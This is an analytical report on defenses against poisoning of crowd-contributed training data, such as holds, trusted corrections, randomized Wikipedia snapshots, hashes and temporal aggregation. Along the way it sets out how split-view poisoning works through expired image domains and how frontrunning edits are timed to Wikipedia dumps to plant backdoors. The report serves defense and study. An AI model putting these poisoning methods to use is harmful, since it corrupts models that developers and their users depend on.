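# Quarantine and Delayed Release as Defenses for Crowd-Contributed Training Data

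## How public contributions reach a model, and where a wait can be inserted

Developers train large AI models on text and images from the public web. Much of this material is crowd-contributed data, meaning that members of the public can write, edit or host it. Examples include Wikipedia articles, comment threads and pictures on personal websites. This openness allows poisoning, which is placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker may simply want the model to favor one car maker over another, or may want to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in a user's question.

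Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get bad examples into the training set, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) instead described two cheap ways to get them in. Both depend on timing, as do some of the defenses the paper proposed. Quarantine keeps collected material out of training until a wait, a review or both are complete. In delayed release, a closely related defense, the publisher of a dataset freezes a copy, holds it for a set period, applies corrections from trusted people and only then lets anyone use it. How much either defense can catch depends on the path a contribution takes.

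### One Wikipedia edit

When a visitor changes a date in an English Wikipedia article, readers see the new text at once on most pages. Another editor may revert the change, or restore the earlier version, and for plain vandalism this often happens within minutes. Developers train on dumps, which are fixed copies of the whole encyclopedia made at set times. Wikipedia offers these dumps and forbids crawlers on the live site.

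When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, English Wikipedia dumps began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several workers ran in parallel, each copying a block of articles in order of article number, and the run took nearly a day. The dump therefore included the changed date only if that version was on the page when a worker reached it.

In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, dropped the mid-month run and began publishing a new set of export files alongside the old ones, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker. Engineers generate the new files from a stored table of page contents, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) explains, and the foundation now directs users to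 them. Timing figures from 2022 describe the older process and may not apply to the new one. With only monthly snapshots, a bad edit that is captured in one stays in the newest available copy for a month, whereas a new copy previously appeared within nineteen days.

Next, someone building a training corpus downloads the dump and uses a script to parse the wiki markup and flatten it into plain text. *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, a page from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, says this step usually discards the record of who made the latest revision and when. Without that record, nobody downstream can easily tell whether the version in the corpus was ten minutes old at the time of the snapshot, or whether editors reverted it an hour later. Wikimedia Enterprise's own dataset, updated in May 2026, keeps the record for about 10.5 million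 English and French articles, along with a machine-learning score for the risk that a revision will need reverting.

The flattened text then goes through the developer's filters with the rest of the data. Wikipedia is a small part of that data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The paper studies a broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites, and estimates the probability of each of three stages: an outsider can place text on the page (3.4%), the text survives the page's conversion to plain text (71.9%), and the result survives the filters that developers use to remove junk (5.5%). The combined probability is about 0.13%.

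That product is an estimate of the pass rate, p, the share of attempted poisoned contributions that end up in the training data. The estimate is probably too high, because the researchers replaced existing comments in already crawled pages with their own text and so didn't account for comments that a site's moderators would have deleted. A defense has to lower p, since an attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the corpus must make about n/p attempts. An earlier training experiment found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, which would require roughly 190,000 pages. If a hold with review caught nine in ten of the comments that now get through, the same attacker would need 1.9 million. However, a crawl of the whole web has no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors to do that review.

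### One linked image

A picture goes through more steps before it reaches a model. Someone posts a photograph on a website and adds alt text, a short description that screen-reading software can speak aloud. Common Crawl, an organization that archives the public web, copies the page during one of its roughly monthly crawls. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched these crawls for image tags with alt text, downloaded the pictures, and discarded very small files and very short captions. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that can score how well a picture matches a caption, to remove poor matches. This eliminated about 90% of the 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion pairs.

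They published a table in which each row gives an image's web address, caption, dimensions and a few scores, but not the image itself. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset runs a program that downloads whatever is at each address. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes the same arrangement for DataComp CommonPool, a later collection of 12.8 billion pairs. Each address points to the image file, and *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) notes that the extraction ignores the page where the image appeared. The person who controls the file may therefore have no connection with the author of the page.

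The dataset's makers therefore look at each picture first, and the user looks at it afterwards, perhaps years later. People still download from these lists. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports an attempt to download from about 372 million DataComp addresses, of which 76.1% returned a file. That figure does not measure how many of the files were the ones the makers had seen.

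### Two kinds of dataset, two attacks

Carlini and colleagues call a list of addresses a distributed dataset and a finished snapshot a centralized one. With a distributed dataset, such as LAION-5B, the maker examines each item but publishes only its address and caption, and users fetch the content later. With a centralized dataset, such as a Wikipedia dump or a Common Crawl archive, the maker copies the content and publishes the copy, so every user gets the same thing. Makers publish lists because storing billions of images is expensive and republishing them raises privacy and copyright problems.

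Split-view poisoning exploits the gap between t and t′. Domain registrations expire, and owners sometimes don't renew them. Someone else can then register the domain, and every address on it in the published list will lead to the new owner's server, which may return a different picture even though the list hasn't changed. The attacker cannot alter the captions, but can read them beforehand and pick domains whose captions suit the attack. The attacker also doesn't need to guess when anyone will download the images, because control of the domain lasts as long as the registration. In 2023, control over 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, would have cost at most $60 a year.

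Frontrunning poisoning is for an attacker whose changes editors will soon undo. Let t be the time when the snapshot copies a page, and Δ the time editors need to find and revert a bad edit. An edit made between t − Δ and t ends up in the snapshot, and the later revert fixes only the live article. An edit made at a random time would usually miss this window, so the attack becomes practical when the attacker can predict t accurately enough. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that an attacker could have got bad edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

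The kind of comment poisoning Graf and colleagues studied needs neither trick. The attacker posts widely and relies on chance for some of the comments to end up in the training data, so a defense that only disrupts the attacker's timing does little to stop it.

### Where a defense can go

The most direct measure is a hold with review, in which the collector freezes the material at time t and nobody trains on it until a trusted person or process has checked it. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with the FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends this kind of freeze to collectors such as Wikipedia. The hold period, T, must be longer than Δ to be useful. The hold is aimed at frontrunning, though in principle a reviewer could catch any contribution they can recognize as bad, including a planted comment. In pre-publication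 review, a website makes the same check earlier and shows a contribution to readers only after someone trusted has approved it.

Reviewing everything is expensive, but Wikipedia's editors already do much of this work for free. A hold with trusted corrections, a defense aimed specifically at frontrunning, makes use of their work. The publisher freezes a copy at time t and waits while editors continue to maintain the live articles. At t + T, the publisher applies to the frozen copy the reverts that trusted editors made in the meantime, then releases the result. The publisher carries over only corrections because taking each page as it stood at t + T would produce an ordinary snapshot with a later date, which an attacker could target instead. The corrections must come from trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

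LAION-5B, a list of links to images, went through something close to the correction step, but only after its release. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION (2024), the nonprofit that published it, withdrew the list, compared it with records from child-protection organizations, removed 2,236 links and released a cleaned version eight months later. By then other people had copies of the original, and LAION could only urge them to delete or clean those copies. If LAION had held the list before first releasing it, it could have made the comparison before anyone copied the list, though this would have caught only links that the partner organizations already knew about.

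Randomized snapshot timing makes collection less predictable without changing how reverts work or adding work for reviewers. If the publisher copies pages in an unpredictable order or at unpredictable times, an attacker has to keep the bad text in place for the whole collection run to be sure it is copied. However, the run must be long compared with Δ, because shuffling the order of a one-hour job helps little when reverts take several hours. An attacker with Sybil accounts, many accounts run by one person posing as many contributors, can also keep putting the text back.

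None of these protects against an expired domain, and holding an address list for longer only gives more registrations time to lapse. Split-view poisoning requires an integrity check. When the dataset's makers first download an image, they compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file is altered, and publish it next to the address. The user's program then hashes the file it downloads and discards it if the two hashes differ. The table for *DataComp* (2023) includes a hash for every image to guard against poisoning, and LAION computed hashes for its images in early 2023 in response to the work of Carlini's group. These hashes protect only users whose software compares them.

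Strict checks also discard a lot of harmless material. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages released as addresses, reports an attempt in August 2026 to recover a sample of 5,000 PDF records. Of these, 40% could still be downloaded, and 56% of the downloaded files matched the archived version byte for byte, so a strict check would have left a user with 23% of the sample. Most of the changed files were presumably not poisoning attempts.

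A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since collection, not that it was safe when collected. A Wikipedia dump that contains a frontrun edit will still match its hash. A provenance check can help in some of these cases because it covers who supplied an item, from where and when, and whether control of the source has changed since. A new domain owner is a warning sign even if the makers of the list visited the domain only after the sale. The NSA recommends keeping provenance records in a signed, append-only log.

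### What the evidence has to settle

The value of a hold depends first on how quickly people find bad contributions. Δ varies between contributions, and Carlini and colleagues expect it to be longer on quiet articles and in languages with few moderators, where a sensible attacker would go. Some bad contributions are never found, and the pass rate p cannot fall below their share, however long T is. Undetected contributions include edits written to look valid to a human reader while still affecting a model.

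How low p has to be depends on how much poison an attack needs. A defense that removed most attempts might stop an attack that needed a fixed percentage of a huge corpus, but if a few hundred documents are enough, an attacker can lose nearly all of their submissions and still succeed.

Holding data back makes it older by the time a model trains on it, and the model or its users can lose far more from a year's hold than from a day's. English Wikipedia receives an edit about every six seconds, by Wikimedia Enterprise's count, so any frozen copy falls behind immediately. Wikimedia Enterprise considers a dated snapshot usually fine for pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, but recommends live data for systems that answer users' questions about current matters.

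## Measurements of edits timed to Wikipedia snapshots

A frontrunning attacker needs to know when the snapshot will copy a page and how long a bad edit is likely to stay there. Carlini and colleagues measured both for Wikipedia in 2022. Vandalizing articles and timing the response would have been the most accurate method, but the researchers thought it would be unethical, so they used only public records. These were the dumps and Wikipedia's edit log, which gives the exact time of every change. Most of the weaknesses in their numbers arise because the log doesn't record which edits were malicious.

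### Predicting the copying time

The dumps didn't record when a worker copied each article, so the researchers inferred the time by comparing each dump with the edit log. If a dump contains an article's Monday edit but not its next edit, from Thursday, the worker must have copied the article between the two. These gaps were often several days long, which is too imprecise to help an attacker.

However, each worker copied its block of articles in numerical order, so the copying time of one article limits the possible times for its neighbors. A worker can't have reached article 5,001 before article 5,000. For each article, the researchers took the latest captured edit among the articles before it in the block and the earliest missed edit among those after it, which gave a much narrower interval for its copying time. They then fitted a straight line through the intervals in each block. On average,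 the line was at most 27 minutes from the true copying time.

The next step was to predict a run that hadn't happened yet. Wikimedia published the start time of each run along with live progress statistics, and workers kept up nearly the same pace from one run to the next. If t₀ is the start of the new run, and the previous run started at t₀′ and copied article i at tᵢ′, the prediction is

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′)

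An article that a worker copied six hours into the June 1 run should therefore come up about six hours into the June 20 run. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the time that the line-fitting method later estimated. The runs were getting slightly faster, so the predictions tended to be a little late, and an attacker could correct for this by editing earlier. Adding the two errors, the researchers estimated that an attacker could, on average, place an edit within an hour of the true copying time.

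### How quickly editors revert

To estimate how long a bad edit survives, the researchers examined every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They counted an edit as a revert if its comment contained one of a fixed set of phrases that editors and their tools tend to leave when undoing an edit. They assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two.

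About half of the reverts came within 5 minutes. About 35% took longer than 30 minutes, 32% longer than an hour and 10% longer than a day. Only about 3% came in the second half of the first hour. Automated tools and people watching the feed of recent changes probably catch obvious vandalism almost at once, while anything they miss stays in place until someone happens to read the article.

Several features of the method make reverts look faster than they were. If a vandal's edit was followed by a harmless one before anyone noticed, the method measured the delay from the harmless edit. Standard phrases are most common in reverts by automated tools, which are quick, and a person who silently deletes a false sentence leaves no such phrase. The curve also pools all articles, so pages with many reverts count for more than quiet ones. Other errors could make reverts of vandalism look slower, since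 editors also revert good-faith changes they disagree with, and these may stay up longer than vandalism.

A bigger problem is that the curve includes only reverted edits. An attacker doesn't need to time an edit that nobody notices, because it will be in every later dump. Research on hoaxes gives some idea of this group. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied fabricated Wikipedia articles and found that editors caught most of them quickly, but a small number survived a long time. Even a study of hoaxes can include only those that someone eventually exposed.

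### The 6.5% estimate

A timed edit can fail because the worker has already copied the page, or because an editor reverts the edit before the worker arrives. Editing earlier lowers the first risk and raises the second. Carlini and colleagues therefore assumed that the attacker edits every page at a fixed offset, a, from its predicted copying time, and looked for the best value of a.

They scored each edit cautiously. Let L and H be the earliest and latest times at which the worker could have copied the article, E the time of the attacker's edit, and R(x) the share of reverts that come within a time x. Then

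score = 0 if E is later than L

score = 1 − R(H − E) otherwise

Suppose the worker copied a page at some point between 14:00 and 14:50. An edit made at 13:50 was certainly in time, and its score is the probability of surviving for an hour, until 14:50, which is about 32%. Its real chance of being copied was higher, because the worker may have copied the page earlier, for example at 14:10. An edit made at 14:05 gets a score of zero, although the worker may not have copied the page yet. The researchers averaged the scores over all articles, and the best value of a gave an average of 0.065.

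The 6.5% figure is the average chance that one timed edit succeeds, so it estimates the pass rate p. It doesn't mean that 6.5% of articles were vulnerable and the rest were safe.

The figure looks too low even by the paper's own revert curve. If 10% of reverts take longer than a day, an attacker could edit every page a day early. Almost every edit would be in time, and about 10% would still be there when the snapshot worker reached the page. The best adjustment should therefore give at least 10%, and it isn't clear why the calculation gave less. The paper's average detection time of 2.5 hours is also hard to reconcile with the curve. The slowest tenth of reverts, which each take more than 24 hours, would alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average, so the real average is probably longer.

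Other simplifications favor the attacker. The researchers chose *a* with hindsight, which they didn't consider a serious flaw because an attacker could estimate it from older dumps. They also ignored IP bans and limits on how fast an account can edit, and said these would probably keep a real attack below 6.5%. These limits matter a lot at scale, because someone who wanted 250 poisoned articles in one dump would need about 3,850 edits (250/0.065) within about a day. Attempts in different months don't accumulate, because editors will have cleaned most of the articles before the next dump. However, the estimate allows only one try per article, and an attacker who cared about particular articles could keep putting the text back.

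Carlini and colleagues argue that 6.5% of Wikipedia is far more than poisoning requires, since earlier attacks worked with about 0.01% of the training data. That comparison is fair for a model trained mostly on Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, and all of the WikiText dataset. But it made up only 1.5% of the Pile, a larger and more varied corpus, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.1% of the Pile. In Dolma 3, where Wikipedia is 0.067% of the documents, the same attack would affect about 0.004%.

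### Other language editions

The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 of the 39 other languages in Wiki-40B, a Wikipedia dataset used to train multilingual models. They couldn't get the German, Chinese and Czech dumps for the dates they studied, and Tagalog had too little data. The estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one.

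The paper attributes this difference mainly to timing, rather than to smaller editions having fewer people looking out for vandalism. A small edition takes less time to copy, so predictions of when a page will be copied have less room for error. It also changes less between dumps, which keeps the copying speed steadier. Results for some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, were close to those for English.

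An attacker might do much better than the lowest estimates indicate. The method finds copying times from edits, so where edits are rare the intervals are wide, which lowers the score. The paper gives Slovak and Slovenian as examples of small editions with very low estimates for this reason. For each language, the researchers also recognized only some of the phrases that mark a revert, often automated ones, which probably made reverts look faster than they were.

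Multilingual datasets tend to depend more on Wikipedia than English ones do. For example, the multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. If the same share of malicious edits reaches a snapshot, they are therefore likely to do more damage in other languages than in English.

### Newer figures on reverts

In May 2026, engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation counted reverts across all of its wikis since 2001 to find out how far back a daily job should look when marking edits as reverted. Their ticket, a *Spike* (short investigation) on revert detection, covers about 467 million reverted revisions. Only 55% of the reverts came within 48 hours of the edit, and 13% took more than a year.

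The engineers instead counted edits as reverted if they fell between two versions of a page with exactly the same text. This catches reverts without a standard comment, but it also produces many false positives. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Evaluate Time to Revert data in the datalake* explains that moving or protecting a page adds an entry to its history without changing the text, which looks like a revert. Revisions with missing text can also match one another. On one English Wikipedia page, this error marked every edit over three months as reverted.

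Errors of this sort may explain a spike in recorded reverts. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, the engineer xcollazo (2026) listed the days on which English Wikipedia had the most reverts of edits from earlier months. April 1, 2026 came first with just over a million, more than three times as many as any other day. The missing-text error seems a likelier cause than the mass revert suggested in the ticket, because the data came from the March snapshot and the error is known to occur at the very end of a snapshot.

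A colleague who checked a sample from English Wikipedia found that half of the apparent reverts after 48 hours were false. Rerunning the count with a tag that the wiki software has added to reverted edits in recent years raised the share of reverts made within 48 hours to 70%, or 78% for the Wikipedias alone. The tag is also limited, because the software apparently looks back only about 15 revisions.

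| Measurement | Method | Share of reverts within a given time |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, English Wikipedia, 2021–22 | Phrases in comments | 50% in 5 minutes, 68% in an hour, 90% in a day |
| Wikimedia Foundation, all wikis since 2001 | Identical text | 55% in 2 days, 70% in 30 days, 87% in a year |
| Wikimedia Foundation, all wikis since 2020 | Software tags | 70% in 2 days |
| Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedias since 2020 | Software tags | 78% in 2 days |

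Carlini and colleagues found that 10% of reverts were still to come after one day, while the tags suggest 22% after two. The newer figure is weaker evidence against a short hold than it seems, because many of the slow reverts have nothing to do with bad edits. Wiktionary editors, for example, added links to other languages for years and then removed them all when another Wikimedia project, Wikidata, took over the job. The colleague suggested using a revert within 48 hours or 15 revisions as the best sign of a bad edit. That may be a sensible way to measure vandalism, but it can't show how long subtle poisoning lasts, because it leaves out every bad edit that took longer to find.

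The tags also show that about 12% of reverted edits on the Wikipedias were reverted in a later calendar month than the one in which they were made. A snapshot taken at the end of the month could have captured these edits even if nobody had timed them. This suggests that an attacker who can write harmless-looking edits has less need to time them to a snapshot, though 12% is not a success rate for poisoning, since many of the reverted edits were made in good faith.

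### How the present exports work

The new files, called MediaWiki Content File Exports, no longer depend on workers that read the live wiki page by page. New edits flow from the wikis into a table of every page's full history. A daily job compares that table with a second one, which holds only each page's current version, and updates the second table where they differ. The engineers chose this design in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Spike* on the current-version table. Separate jobs are scheduled to turn the two tables into files on the 1st of each month, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*.

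The export's start date is predictable, and other details suggest that the cut-off for edits may be too, although the tickets don't give the exact time. The engineers track the history table's freshness one calendar day at a time. In the Wikimedia Foundation's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review*, for example, they found that about 99.6% of the edits from August 28, 2025 had arrived within 24 hours. If the last update before an export closes at midnight, every article has the same cut-off, and an attacker no longer has to work out when a worker will reach each page. By the 2022 curve, an edit made five minutes before midnight would survive about half the time, compared with the 6.5% estimated for the old system. But the attacker would have to make all the edits in those few minutes, so limits on editing speed would be a bigger obstacle and the burst of edits would be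 easier to spot.

The cut-off could also be later than the 1st, at least for large wikis. In a full test of the history export, English Wikipedia took just over 26 hours. The system handles the 26 largest wikis one at a time, and together they took almost six days. It is unclear from the tickets whether a job that starts on the 4th leaves out edits from the 2nd and 3rd. If it includes them, some reverts from the first days of the month will get into the files by accident, and each wiki's cut-off will depend on its place in the queue.

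The closest thing to the hold with trusted corrections that Carlini and colleagues proposed is a monthly check of the history table against the live database. Wikimedia Foundation engineers developed it in *Tune Reconciliation mechanism to do historic runs (all revisions, all wikis)*. It looks for revisions that never reached the table and pages that should no longer be there. A trial in December 2024 found about 9.7 million mismatched revisions for English Wikipedia, roughly 90% of them connected with deleted pages. Without a repair, an article that administrators had deleted as a hoax could have stayed in the exports. The engineers removed most of the leftover revisions in early 2025, before the new files became public. But the check only makes the table match the wiki. It doesn't look for bad edits, and a revert made after the cut-off doesn't appear until the next month's export.

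When a wiki's export is complete, the system writes a list of SHA-256 hashes, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. Users can compare these with the hashes of their downloaded files to check that the download is intact.

The old system also still exists. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page describes all the old XML dumps as deprecated, but in early 2026 an engineer wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that there was no plan to remove the old system's pages-articles file. Scripts for extracting training text have usually taken this file as input, and the new exports have no direct equivalent. Developers who still use it may be getting pages from much the same process that Carlini and colleagues studied, now run once a month. The timings have probably changed, since the engineers have moved the old dumps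 to a different computing platform.

### What Wikimedia did after the disclosure

Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia about the attack before publishing, and the researchers acknowledged the vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues also told them about both proposed defenses, a randomized copying order and a hold with trusted reverts. The tickets on the new exports' design, schedule and publication mention neither defense. This is only weak evidence that the foundation decided against them, because it could have recorded such a decision elsewhere.

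The engineers said they built the new system to simplify the code and improve reliability. Dropping the mid-month run also halved the number of snapshots an attacker can target each year. A reply to The Anome in *SQL metadata files problem* confirms that the companion database tables have followed the same schedule since then.

Cautious users can create their own hold with the full-history export. Someone who wants English Wikipedia as it stood on March 1 can wait for the April history file, which also contains the edits made during March. They can then find March 1 versions that editors reverted in the following weeks and use the corrected text instead. They would have to decide which editors to trust, and their copy would be a month old before they started.

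## Calculations and proofs of what waiting can stop

Wikipedia's revert times allow a rough estimate of how many bad edits a waiting period would stop. Let S(t) be the share of eventually reverted edits that are still on the page after time t. On the revert curve that Carlini and colleagues published, S is 0.50 after five minutes, 0.32 after an hour and 0.10 after a day. The curve covers only reverted edits, so the calculation also needs q, the share of bad edits that someone eventually reverts.

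### Holding a frozen copy

Suppose an attacker changes a page just before the publisher freezes it for a hold of length T. The bad edit gets through if nobody ever catches it, which happens to a share 1 − q of such edits, or if someone catches it only after the hold has ended. The pass rate is therefore

p = (1 − q) + q·S(T)

If editors eventually catch all vandalism, q is 1 and a one-day hold lets through S(24 hours), or 10% of it. Carlini and colleagues make much the same argument for a hold. Waiting a day instead of five minutes raises the share of vandalism reverted in time from 50% to 90%, which cuts what remains to a fifth. An attacker can't improve on this by editing earlier, since an edit made an hour before the freeze has to survive for 25 hours. The 10% is probably too low, because the curve includes reverts by anyone and the publisher would apply only those by trusted editors.

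The 10% is higher than the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated with no defense because this model assumes the attacker's timing is perfect, while their estimate allowed for timing errors. Without a hold, nearly every edit would get in under this model.

Longer holds bring smaller and smaller gains. A small study in The Signpost (2009), English Wikipedia's community newspaper, searched the histories of 100 randomly chosen articles for the latest clear case of vandalism in each. It found 25 cases, two of them still uncorrected. The median time to correction was four minutes, but the slower corrections followed a power law, in which S(t) falls in proportion to t^(−α), with α estimated between 0.25 and 0.40. In the newer data, the drop from 0.32 at one hour to 0.10 at one day corresponds to an α of about 0.37, within that range.

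With α between 0.25 and 0.40, doubling the hold removes only 16% to 24% of the bad edits that the shorter hold lets through. Removing 90% of them requires a hold at least 300 times as long. If the newer curve kept falling at the same rate after the first day, a week's hold would let through about 5% of bad edits and a month's about 3%. These extrapolations may be optimistic, because in Wikimedia's count with software tags, 22% of reverts came more than two days after the edit.

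### Copying pages in random order

A publisher can instead copy the pages in random order over a window W, so that each page is equally likely to come up at any moment. An edit made at the start of the run gets through if it is still there when its page comes up. Its chance of success is the average of S over the whole run, and the pass rate is

p = (1 − q) + q·(1/W)∫₀ᵂ S(t) dt

The best time for an attacker to make a single edit is at the start of the run. A later edit may come too late to be captured, and an earlier one gives editors more time to revert it. The formula assumes that the attacker doesn't restore the text after a revert, though an attacker with Sybil accounts might.

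With q = 1 and a 24-hour run, p is roughly 17%. Carlini and colleagues don't give this figure; it comes from joining their published points with straight lines on a logarithmic time axis. On that curve, a bad edit is on the page for an average of about 0.4 hours of the first hour and 3.7 hours of the next 23, or 4.1 hours out of 24. Using a linear time axis gives 22%. Because S can never rise, the published points alone limit p to between 11% and 33%.

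Carlini and colleagues calculate that the same defense would protect 89.5% of articles, a pass rate of 10.5%. They use the formula 1 − Δ/W, where Δ is the average time to detect vandalism, which they take as 2.5 hours. This would be correct if every bad edit stayed up for exactly 2.5 hours, but on their curve half of the edits are gone within five minutes and a tenth outlast the whole run.

A one-day run will certainly copy any edit that stays up for a full day, so leaving the edit up for a month doesn't help the attacker further. The correct average therefore counts no edit for more than 24 hours, which gives the 4.1 hours above. An ordinary average counts the full month, which should make the defense look worse than it is. The 2.5-hour figure instead makes the defense look better than it is, because it is too short to fit the paper's own curve.

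The Signpost printed all of its correction times, which show how much a few late reverts can raise an ordinary average. The 23 corrected cases lasted 124 hours on average, but only 14 hours without the longest, which stood for 106 days. Using 124 hours as Δ would give a pass rate of over 500%. Capping each case at 24 hours gives an average of 4.2 hours and a pass rate of 18%. The close match with 17% must be partly luck in so small a sample. Several readers also objected at the time that a random sample of articles isn't a random sample of vandalism.

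A larger and older dataset is similarly skewed. In *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*, Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave examined 3,574 edits, made by May 2003, that deleted most of a Wikipedia page. The damage lasted 7.7 days on average, but the median was 2.8 minutes. For a 24-hour run, the median would suggest that random order protects 99.8% of pages, while the average would give a negative percentage.

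### Why a hold does better than shuffling

Against a single edit, a hold with corrections always does at least as well as random copying over the same length of time. S only falls, so its average over a day can't be lower than its value at the end of the day. On the interpolated curve, a hold of about nine hours lowers p to 17%, which random copying takes 24 hours to reach. If the curve keeps falling at the same rate, random copying would need between three and four days to reach 10%.

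Combining random-order copying with a holding period adds little. If the publisher copies pages in random order over a day and then holds each page for another day, a single edit has to survive between 24 and 48 hours, which lowers p from 10% to just under 9%.

Random copying is practical because the publisher doesn't have to decide which editors to trust or merge their corrections into a frozen copy, but it depends on copying pages one by one. If Wikimedia's newer exports have a single cut-off for all articles, as seems possible, the publisher could randomize only the cut-off time. The average pass rate for edits made at the start of the window would still be about 17%, but the same cut-off would apply to all of the attacker's edits. One time in 24, it would come within the first hour, and at least 32% of the edits would get in. An attacker who needs only one successful month might accept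 those odds.

### Edits that nobody catches

So far q has been 1, which is surely too generous to the editors. Suppose they eventually catch 80% of bad edits. The formula for a hold becomes

p = 0.2 + 0.8·S(T)

A one-day hold now passes 28%, and even an endless hold passes 20%. Random copying over a day passes about 34%. The publisher would gain more from better detection than from a longer wait. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the pass rate of a one-day hold to 19%, which is less than the 20% that an endless hold passes at q = 0.8.

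Nobody knows the value of q for poisoning, and for subtle errors the distinction between "late" and "never" may not matter much. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) tracked 762 citations of papers that journals had withdrawn. Editors corrected many quickly, but the median time to correction was 1,344 days (about 3.7 years), and for papers in the life sciences it was 2,720 days. An attacker's false sentence might look more or less suspicious than these neglected citations did. Still, a hold of any practical length would have let more than half of them through.

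Wikimedia's *What is the efficiency of Automoderator in countering vandalism on wikis?*, a plan for evaluating an automatic reverting tool, uses a working definition of vandalism that includes only edits someone reverted within 12 hours. Anyone who estimated S(t) from such data would conclude that a 12-hour hold stops all vandalism.

### From pass rates to attacker effort

For each of these pass rates p, the table gives n/p, the number of edits an attacker needs for n poisoned pages. It uses n = 250, the number of malicious documents that *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites as enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters.

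| Defense | p if q = 1 | Edits for 250 pages | p if q = 0.8 | Edits for 250 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with edits made five minutes before copying | 50% | 500 | 60% | 420 |
| Random order over 24 hours | 17% | 1,470 | 34% | 740 |
| One-day hold with corrections | 10% | 2,500 | 28% | 890 |
| Endless hold with corrections | 0% | No number is enough | 20% | 1,250 |

These numbers would produce 250 successes on average. To be 95% sure of getting 250 pages past a one-day hold at q = 1, an attacker would need about 2,760 edits, assuming each edit succeeds or fails independently.

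A one-day hold thus makes the attacker do five times as much work if editors catch everything, and about twice as much if they miss a fifth. An attacker with a script could manage either. The greater obstacle may be that most of the edits would be publicly reverted. At q = 1, editors would revert about 2,250 of the 2,500 edits within a day, and someone might notice a pattern and look for the rest. The model doesn't account for this because it treats each edit separately.

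It also leaves out the attacker's choice of edit. Even if q = 0.8 for bad edits as a whole, an attacker who can recognize the kind of change that editors miss will make only those changes. For this attacker, q is close to zero and p is close to 1, so 250 poisoned pages take little more than 250 edits with or without a hold.

### Measuring an attack in months

Counting edits is little help in assessing an attacker who can post almost without limit. Earlier defenses with mathematical guarantees tolerate only a limited number of poisoned samples, often no more than 0.1% of the dataset, and an attacker with enough accounts can quickly exceed that limit. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) addresses this problem by putting limits on when the attack takes place, since an attacker can rent more accounts but can't go back in time to start the attack earlier.

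In their model, every item of data has a birth date, the time when it became available for collection. They measure time in whole periods, such as months, and describe an attack with two numbers:

earliness = (end of data collection) − (earliest poisoned date) + 1

duration = (latest poisoned date) − (earliest poisoned date) + 1

If collection ends in December and the poisoned items date from August to October, the attack has an earliness of five months and a duration of three. Good items that the attacker removed also count as poisoned.

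The guarantees depend on the assumption that attackers can't set the dates directly. A poisoned item can't be dated before the attack began or after it ended. Attackers can still choose when to post, and they can block somebody else's upload and resubmit it so that it gets a later date.

How well the assumption holds depends on where the dates come from. Wikipedia's servers record the time of each revision, so an editor can't backdate one. The date on a web page is much weaker evidence, because the site's owner can write any date there. Wang and Feizi suggest that a collector that gathers data continuously can use the time it first saw each item. That time has to be recorded for the content itself, because if a collector dates a picture by when its web address first appeared in a list, someone who buys the expired domain can give a new picture an old date.

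First-seen dates also matter for text that stays online. A page poisoned in one day may appear in every later crawl, so a collector who dated text by crawl would spread that day's attack over years of training data.

### The proof for 24 monthly models

Wang and Feizi's defense, temporal aggregation, trains a separate classifier on each month's data. A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed list. The latest k classifiers vote on the label for each new item, and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed order of labels settles ties. Each month's new classifier replaces the oldest one in the vote.

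Suppose 24 classifiers, the last of them trained on December's data, vote 20 to 4 for label A over label B. Could an attack that began in June or later have changed the outcome? No poisoned item is dated before June, so the 17 classifiers from earlier months are the same as they would have been without the attack, however many items the attacker posted. The attacker may entirely control the other seven.

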